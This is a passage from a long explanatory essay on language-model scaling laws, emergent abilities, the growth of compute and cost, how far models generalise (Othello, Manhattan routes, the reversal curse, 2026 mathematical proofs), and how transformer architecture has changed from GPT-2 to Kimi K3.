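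Liu and Gore (2026) disagree with all of these. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, they argue that the exponents depend little on the data. They attribute the data exponent to softmax, the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As predictions become confident, softmax shrinks the corrections from each training step, so that the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. Attention also uses softmax, and *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent of 1/3 in toy models whenever a single softmax layer has to produce a sharply peaked distribution.

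For model size, Liu and Gore rely on an effect from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). A model stores far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. This interference is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. Together with a similar effect for the number of layers, this gives an exponent of 1/3 for size as well, close to the fitted values of 0.35 and 0.37.

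If language itself sets the exponents, a different mix of training data could make the curve steeper. But if Liu and Gore are right, better data and ordinary changes to the transformer only shift the curve down, and a hundredfold increase in compute will always leave about 46% of the reducible loss. A larger reduction would require a system to which their mechanisms don't apply, perhaps one without softmax. Both theories could be right for their own cases, since Cagnetta's concerns models that are short of data, while Liu and Gore's concerns models that are trained on each text once and stopped before they have finished learning from it.

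### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

Users notice whether a model can do a task, not how low its loss is, and progress on tasks has often looked abrupt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Its examples include three-digit addition and subtraction, at which GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

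Scale has solved at least one problem that experts had attributed to the predictive architecture. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the network design or next-token prediction itself caused the failure, and suggested training a model that could read in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed the test using the same basic design and objective as GPT-3.

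Part of the abruptness comes from how people score tests. If a sum has a ten-token answer and earns a point only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time will score 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The loss on those tokens falls steadily, from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.01, but the test score stays near zero for a long time before it climbs.

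Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many reported jumps are illusions of this kind. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts, they re-plotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. They allowed that some jumps might be real. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six of their tasks improved while the scores were still near chance, but they did not think this explained everything, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model has to get only one token right.

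Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate the two explanations in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared their scores with their loss, regardless of size. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and maths problems in English and Chinese, models of every size scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer, which has no cut-off. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer, but the lack of improvement before the threshold is hard to explain as a scoring artefact.

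Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition many times, changing only the random starting point. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. Some models of a given size had learned a method that works for longer numbers, and others had not. In such a case, more scale raises the odds of learning the method, and a single series of models can show a jump at a size that depends partly on chance.

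*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of several thousand open models in general use that found no sharp transition on any of twelve popular tests. Du's team had seen a threshold on four tests, including two of these twelve. The results probably differ because Du's models all had the same training data, while the open models had many different mixtures. That would put the threshold in a different place for each model and blur it in the average.

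Michaud's account of skills allows for both sudden and gradual improvement. If a model acquires skills one at a time, its score will jump on a test that needs a single skill and rise gradually on a test that needs hundreds. Michaud and colleagues found both patterns in the loss on individual tokens, though gradual improvement was more common.

Developers can predict a model's loss without knowing which tasks it will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 28 of them did not improve regularly with scale. On some tasks it got worse, on some it went up and down, and on others it showed no trend. Loss is a much better guide to capability among models trained on the same data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), such models are equally capable when their loss is equal, even if their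 sizes and network designs differ. Forecasters can say with some confidence that the next pretrained model will predict text better, but with much less confidence which new tasks it will be able to do.

### How far size and compute have grown

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and PaLM had 540 billion in 2022. Growth then stalled for dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. The Chinchilla paper had shown that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and large models are expensive to run.

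Total size started to rise again with mixture-of-experts designs. Google's Switch Transformer had used one to reach 1.7 trillion parameters by 2021, but the approach took several more years to become standard. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is on the scale of a trillion parameters, and the largest open-weight models of 2026 have two to three trillion. As in DeepSeek V3, far fewer parameters are used for each token. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models uses 22 billion. By that measure, many leading models are smaller than GPT-3 was.

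Training compute has grown more steadily. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates for some later models, along with their scores on its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
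| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about fourfold a year from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4. But OpenAI's GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4, which had come out more than two years earlier, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The fourfold yearly rise therefore applies to the largest models, while compute for the typical leading model has grown more slowly.

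Models that use more compute are also not always more capable. Grok 4 used roughly 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, yet the two have nearly the same score. This is consistent with the scaling formula, because its constants hold for only one training recipe at a time. Recipes have improved enough to outweigh a large difference in scale, so extrapolating capability from compute alone gives misleading results.

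### Speed, price and generality

The forecast also predicts that AI will get faster, which depends on chips and on how efficiently models use them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work as a year before. Users do not necessarily get their answers sooner, because reasoning models use much of the gain to write more before they reply.

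*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running AI models on several standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stiffer competition, the paper attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. The rate depended heavily on the level of performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for a high score but only 1.7-fold for a low one.

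Epoch AI's estimate of September 2026 is higher, at about 13-fold a year. The two figures need not conflict, because they cover different periods and tests, and Gundlach and colleagues found a wide spread. Both describe how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls. But the cost of running the tests on the models current at the time stayed flat or rose, because better models were larger and wrote more.

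Generality is harder to measure. Kaplan and colleagues found an early sign of it in 2020, when they trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and tested them on books and Wikipedia. Loss was higher on the unfamiliar text, but as the models grew it fell by about as much as it did on the web pages, so improvement on one kind of text carried over to others. With GPT-3, a single model could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, and by 2022 researchers were testing such models on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. On dozens of them, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Since GPT-4, leading models have accepted images as well as text.

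The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from GPT-4's 126 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 159 in April 2026, or about 11 points a year. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind since January 2026, so the rise does not depend on the secrets of one or two companies. But the index is an average, and a model could gain ten points by getting better at mathematics and programming while remaining poor at something the tests leave out.

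### What could stop the growth

Hoffmann's rule helps explain why developers worry about running out of text. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would ideally use about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. A run a hundred times larger would need ten times as many tokens, about 410 trillion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that training sets would reach this limit between 2026 and 2032. Training small models for longer brings the date forward.

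How much models gain from rereading the same text depends partly on why loss falls as a power law. If models learn skills in order of how common they are, rereading offers little, because repeated passes over a corpus "do not create new rare skills", as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) puts it. Liu and Gore instead think that the number of training steps limits pretraining, and that developers can keep lowering the loss by reusing a collection once it is large and varied enough. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage of text in a different way, because the model writes its own training text.

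Electricity puts a physical limit on training runs. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip in the industry, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and roughly half that in a real training run. Finishing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the compute used for Grok 4, in 100 days would take about 116,000 of these chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs around 1.4 kilowatts, or about 160 megawatts in total. A run a hundred times larger, on the same chips and schedule, would need 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. If the compute used in record runs keeps rising fourfold a year, they would reach that size before the end of 2028. More efficient chips and longer runs would reduce the power needed, and companies can split a run between several sites. Allowing for such measures, Epoch AI projected in 2024 that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible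 by 2030, with power and chip manufacturing as the tightest constraints. Such a run would use 400 times Grok 4's compute and, under the scaling formula, remove about two thirds of the reducible loss.

Money may run short sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Three more years at Anthropic's rate would bring its spending to about $2.5 trillion a year, which no company could pay from revenues close to today's.

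Chip production limits how fast training compute can grow over the long run. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs can grow faster than that only temporarily, by taking a bigger share of the chips. Halving the reducible loss takes a little under three years if compute grows fourfold a year, and more than four years if it grows 2.5-fold.

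## Whether predictors generalise beyond their training data

Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict new text that resembles its training text. Many of the things people hope to get from AI require solving problems whose answers nobody has written down. Success on cases outside the training data is called generalisation, and some kinds are much harder than others. A sceptic who shows that models fail at one kind and an enthusiast who shows that they succeed at another can therefore both be right.

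### Four grades of generalisation

The easiest form of generalisation is to a new example of a familiar problem. A model whose training text contained many sums of three-digit numbers, but never 417 + 385, still answers 802 when given that sum.

Generalising to a new combination of known parts is harder. A model's training data may include taxi rides along every street in Manhattan but no ride from one particular corner to another. To write directions for that ride, the model has to combine parts of different rides.

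A model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Someone types "lamp = pmal7, river = revir7, stone =" and the model answers "enots7". Its parameters don't change, so it has to pick up the rule from the prompt.

The hardest grade of generalisation is solving a new kind of problem, for which the training data contain neither the answer nor a method that works. The clearest example is a famous conjecture that no known technique has settled. The boundary of this grade is debatable, because even a very original proof uses established results and could be described as a large new combination of them.

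### Why prediction can favour rules over memorising

A model with enough room could lower its training loss simply by storing its training text. One reason to expect better comes from the link between prediction and compression. Surprise in bits measures the space a text takes up only for readers who already have the model. Any other reader needs a copy of the model too, so the full cost of the message is:

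description length = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model

*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) explains that in a good message, the model contains the regularities that many samples share, so they need to be stated only once, and the second term contains the details of each sample.

There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. Storing the sum of one pair takes about 11 bits, so a list of all the sums takes about 9 million bits. A program that adds might take 500 bits, and it gets every sum right. The program is shorter than the list once the data contain more than about 45 pairs, so varied data favour learning the rule over memorising the answers.

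Ordinary training does not penalise a model for its own size, so something else has to discourage memorising, and limited capacity may be what does so. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers, some of them on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, they memorised until they reached that limit and then relied more on reusable patterns, while the amount they retained about individual passages fell. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, whereas its 15 trillion training tokens take up about 7,000 gigabytes. It may have memorised some passages, but it can have stored only a small fraction of its training text.

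*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows models switching between memorising and generalising. In one task, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next. It can memorise the urns used in training and guess which one the balls come from, or it can count the colours drawn so far, which also works for new urns. The transformer behaved as if it were memorising when trained on few urns and counting when trained on many. At intermediate numbers, it first learned to count, then drifted towards memorising as training went on. The paper explains this as a trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity, and a formula with three fitted constants reproduced the transformer's predictions almost perfectly.

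*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) found that the parts of a small transformer that memorise and the parts that generalise are largely independent, so limited room may not explain why models switch from one to the other. The paper suggests instead that the outcome depends on which part learns faster, and that more varied tasks slow the memorising part down. Whatever the cause, the switch is sharp. In the mathematical model in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training on 10 tasks makes the loss on new tasks rise over time, while training on 100 makes it fall steadily. The training loss falls in both cases, so a developer who watched only the training loss would miss the difference.

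What a predictor learns from one kind of data can help it predict very different kinds. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. It shrank pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It also compressed recorded speech more than a specialised format did. Presumably Chinchilla adapted to each picture from the bytes it had already seen, which would be in-context learning without any words. A tiny transformer trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the same pictures. These figures exclude the size of the models. A version of Llama 2 shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the compressed text and the model together take up fourteen gigabytes.

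Theory only partly supports the hope that compression brings generalisation. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a short description of a trained network limits its likely error on new data. On two standard image collections, a bound on the description's length, computed during training, tracked the actual error with correlations above 0.9. But the proof, like Cao and Vempala's, covers only new data from the same source as the training data, and no theorem of this sort guarantees success on a new kind of problem.

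### The board inside an Othello predictor

Researchers can use board games to check what a predictor has learned, because they know the rules and can compute the true position. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must enclose and flip at least one opposing disc, so whether a move is legal depends on the discs already on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated Othello games, written as plain lists of moves. The model received no rules and no picture of the board. After training, its top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. The team then chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the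 model had not just memorised games. This shows a limited form of generalisation, since many positions from the missing games can also arise from other openings.

To find out how the model did this, Li and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. The probes got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, against 26.2% on an untrained model. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the team also edited the internal numbers to change one disc on the represented board. The predicted moves changed to fit the new position, averaging 0.12 errors instead of 2.68. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, where memorised games would not have helped.

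The simplest kind of probe had failed at first, when it was trained to classify discs as black or white. The follow-up *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that this kind of probe succeeds when it is trained to classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. The model had encoded the board in those terms, rather than by colour as a person would.

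Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and again found a representation of the board inside them. With the full set of random games, the models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when they predicted one move, but 3 to 6% of the time when they predicted two in a row.

### Manhattan and the planets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested transformers on a larger world than Othello, the streets of Manhattan. They turned taxi trips into lists of turns, each preceded by the trip's start and destination, and trained the transformers to predict the next turn. One model was trained only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal,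 and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of the trips it had never seen.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw a street map from the models' routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors in the routes could not explain this, because adding errors to real routes at the same rate gave a much more accurate map. The models also handled detours poorly. When the researchers forced a random detour at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to under 70%.

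Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same models in *World Modeling in Transformers* and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model. The table shows how many intersections and streets they could recover from each model's internal numbers, and how often the model completed a difficult ride without an illegal turn.

| Training routes | Intersections recovered | Streets recovered | Rides without an illegal turn |
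|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

The model trained on random walks has a good internal map but sometimes loses track of its location. It stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long trips, which were rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens until the signal for another exceeds it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The map reconstructed from the model's routes was therefore a poor guide to its internal map. The original finding still holds, though, for the two models trained on shortest routes.

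Both games and maps suggest that variety matters more than quality. When Vafa and colleagues tested the Othello models, the one trained on expert tournament games usually failed to recognise that two openings led to the same position, while the one trained on random games did well. Experts and efficient drivers visit few of the possible situations, so a model can predict them without learning the whole system. (The tournament collection was also far smaller, which probably made things worse.)

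Physics is a harder case because a model can predict well without using the true law. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, decades before Isaac Newton explained those shapes by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits accurately, then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. The forces it gave followed a nonsensical law that differed from one set of solar systems to another.

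*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to choices in the set-up. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it first had to learn which positions lie next to each other, and it did so poorly. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added some noise during training to keep errors from building up, the model fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited attention to the most recent positions, the model came to represent Newton's forces. They knew which law they were looking for, which a scientist working on an unsolved problem does not. But the original simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse, and learning Newton's law would not have improved the model's predictions.

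### Four experiments that found limits

The best-known evidence against generalisation comes from four experiments between 2023 and 2025.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Asked who composed the piece, the model was right 96.7% of the time. Given the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%, whereas a person who knows one direction usually knows the other.

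The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A", concerns how models store facts, since GPT-4 easily reverses a fact given in its prompt. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training in one direction leaves the weights for the other direction at exactly zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training in both directions largely removes the problem, and *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) got a similar benefit by also training on reversed text. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs that even a model trained in both directions stores them as separate entries rather than as one general fact. Models trained in one direction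 still have this weakness in 2026, but it does less harm in practice because important facts appear in both orders and a model with a search tool can look up the rest.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on multiplication problems of different lengths. It got 59% of products right with three-digit numbers and 4% with four-digit numbers. They concluded that transformers match pieces of calculations they have seen and that errors build up over the steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber replied in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). They trained the much smaller GPT-2 to write out the steps, then gradually removed them. The resulting model multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. The limit that Dziri's team found therefore came from the training, at least for this task.

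*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) tested models on reworded school maths problems. New names and numbers lowered the best models' scores only slightly, but an irrelevant remark lowered them much more. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but a model that treats the remark as an instruction subtracts 5. Such remarks lowered scores by up to 65%, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview lost 17.5 points. Critics replied that chance could explain many of the smaller drops, and that the new numbers were often larger, which made the sums harder. Neither point explains the larger drops caused by irrelevant remarks, although school pupils also tend to assume that every number in a problem is there for a reason.

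In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. The models solved small versions, but by ten discs, or 1,023 moves, their accuracy was close to zero. Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models had run into limits on the length of their output and could write a short program to solve much larger towers. He also argued that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution. But the models had failed a solvable river crossing that took 11 moves while solving a Tower of Hanoi that took 31. The tower is much more common on the web, so familiarity probably mattered more than the length of the solution.

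AI systems can now carry out long chains of exact steps. The proof checker would have rejected the Riemann proof if any of its 17 million lines had contained an error. Errors did not accumulate because feedback from the checker allowed the system to correct mistakes before continuing. The models in the earlier experiments mostly had to answer without such feedback.

### The record of 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, which accounts for some of the difference. The questions are new, but experts already knew the answers, so most of the exam tests the first two grades of generalisation.

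ARC-AGI comes closer to the third. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. In December 2024, the ARC Prize organisation reported 87.5% for a version of OpenAI's o3 that used a very large amount of computing power and had been trained on many of the public practice puzzles. Scores started near zero again on a harder edition released in 2025, but by February 2026 Google reported 77.1% on it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The third edition, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions, and the leading models scored below 1% at its launch.

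For the hardest grade, the best evidence comes from open problems in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The statement concerns two ways to combine the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand operations. Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The proofs confirm this, and both have versions in Lean.

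One success could be luck, so a count is more informative. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", which the LessWrong author djbinder published in December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The most in any earlier year was four.

The count also tests the common explanation that AI's results come mainly from brute force. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, and a fast machine might find one by trying a great many cases. If that were AI's main strength, most of its results would be counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The most frequently mentioned problems are not necessarily the hardest, and the list covers only mathematics, but the pattern is hard to explain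 by brute force.

### How much of this comes from prediction

The Othello, Manhattan and solar-system models learned by prediction alone, without rewards for good answers, and the first two had no tools. Their results show that a pure predictor can handle new cases and new combinations when its training data are varied enough. GPT-3, also a pure predictor, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Prediction alone can therefore produce the first three grades of generalisation, though not reliably.

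No such evidence exists for the fourth. The systems behind the 2026 proofs were trained with reinforcement learning, and they could write long chains of reasoning and check their work. GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining loss but very different capability scores, which suggests that these additions matter a great deal.

Search makes pretraining's contribution harder to isolate. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. With a program that recognises correct proofs, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, even though the model itself has not improved. Random search would fail, though. If a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, a random string has one chance in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of matching it. Training must first make the correct steps likely enough for search to find, and the published results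 do not show how much of this came from pretraining. Developers could find out by giving the same tools, checker and computing budget to a model that has had no reinforcement learning.

*Epicycles All The Way Down* doubts that reasoning solves the underlying problem, because a model also learns to reason by picking up patterns in its training. If those patterns are wrong, the reasoning will be wrong too. This is a serious worry where nobody can check the answer, but in mathematics a checker can reject bad reasoning regardless of how the model arrived at it.

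### Leaked answers, uneven ability and the dense net

Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in the June 2026 Yale Review essay that test scores overstate AI's abilities. One reason is contamination, in which test questions or close copies appear in the training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Humanity's Last Exam has circulated since early 2025, so leaked answers may have raised some scores on it. Leaked answers cannot explain the proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved before. At most, the training data included an overlooked paper that contained the main idea, and finding and completing that idea would still be useful work.

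Mitchell's second objection is that AI ability is uneven. A person who is good at one task is usually good at similar ones, but a model can solve an advanced problem and then fail an easy one after a small change of wording. The Yale Review also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that these models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". The mathematical results do not refute this, because they come from a field where computers can check the answers. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that leading models could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The failure on the third edition of ARC-AGI at its launch also suggests that models generalise poorly. AI can still progress rapidly while its ability is uneven, but a high score in one field is weak evidence of ability in another.

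Mitchell also warns that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had more often measured the malignant lesions. The shortest-route models of Manhattan similarly give excellent directions despite having a poor internal map of the streets. Formal proofs are safer in this respect, because a proof that passes the checker is correct whatever produced it.

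Yuan Cao, who left Google DeepMind to co-found the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model is "a very, very dense net". More data and parameters make the mesh finer, but some holes always remain. In Cao's view, people come up with new ideas by revising their concepts, whereas a trained model has fixed parameters and can only recombine what it has stored. Cao therefore wants to combine language models with symbolic systems, whose concepts can change after training.

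Fixed parameters are a weaker constraint than this suggests. An addition program never changes, yet it gives correct answers to sums that nobody has written down. A language model can also define a new concept in its working notes and use it later, because the notes become part of its input. The notes are lost unless someone saves them, so Cao has a point about lasting learning, but being unable to retain a new idea is different from being unable to produce one.

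"Recombine" also needs a definition. If it covers any arrangement of known symbols and established results, then human mathematicians only recombine as well, and the claim sets no meaningful limit. If it means staying close to combinations in the training data, the 2026 proofs count strongly against the claim. Cao could fairly reply that some of those systems were more than language models, since they worked with proof checkers, which are symbolic programs. But a checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so the ideas in the proof have to come from somewhere else.

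Originality is hard to test outside mathematics. Unreasonable Labs says that when asked for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, its system proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar answer. Scientists had already been publishing papers on such lattices for decades. A better test of Cao's claim would be whether researchers adopt concepts or questions that an AI system introduced first. Counting solved problems cannot test the claim, because people had posed every problem on the list.

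## How network design has changed since GPT-2

Cao hopes to overcome the limits of language models by combining them with a different kind of system. Most developers have kept modifying the transformer instead. After seven years of changes, a leading model differs from OpenAI's GPT-2 in almost every part, but each pass through the network still produces a probability for every possible next token.

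The largest version of GPT-2 was GPT-2 XL. A good modern counterpart is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Its October successor, K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more training after pretraining, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and the main design change affects only 24 of 93 layers. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models in early December.

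### GPT-2 beside Kimi K3

The figures for GPT-2 XL come mainly from *LLM Architecture Gallery*, and those for K3 from its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Part | GPT-2 XL (2019) | Kimi K3 (2026) | Main purpose of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A probability for every possible next token | Same | No change |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion, all used for every token | 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion per token | Accuracy |
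| Layers | 48 | 93 | Accuracy |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens | Longer tasks |
| Vocabulary | About 50,000 tokens | About 160,000 tokens | Cost, since the same text needs fewer tokens |
| Attention | Full attention in every layer | Full in 24 layers, linear in 69 | Cost |
| Feed-forward part | One block per layer | 896 experts in almost every layer, 16 of them used per token, plus 2 shared | Cost |
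| Position | A learned vector for each position | No position vectors | Accuracy on long texts |
| Links between layers | Each layer adds its output to a running total | Layers can also draw on earlier outputs selectively | Accuracy |
| Activation function | GELU | SiTU, which limits large values | Stability |

Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, traces the same history in *22,580*. The title is the number of copies of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, that would fit inside K3. Compared with GPT-2 XL, K3 is about 1,900 times the size and uses about 70 times as many parameters per token.

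Most of the changes make the model more efficient to run. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka identifies the links between layers as one clear exception. In GPT-2, each layer receives only the running total of what the earlier layers have added. K3's layers can also receive earlier outputs, weighted by attention scores. This lowers the loss slightly but consistently, and adds about 4% overhead in training and 2% in use.

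DeepSeek widened the running total instead, so that several copies of it pass through the network in parallel and mix at each layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, explains that unrestricted mixing often made training unstable. If every layer amplified the signal by just 10%, it would be more than 300 times stronger after 61 layers. DeepSeek therefore requires the matrix of mixing weights to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to one. Mixing then only averages the copies, which cannot amplify the signal.

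GPT-2 had a position vector for each of its 1,024 positions, so it could not represent a 1,025th. Most later models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. K3 uses neither method, because its linear layers process the text in order and so already distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

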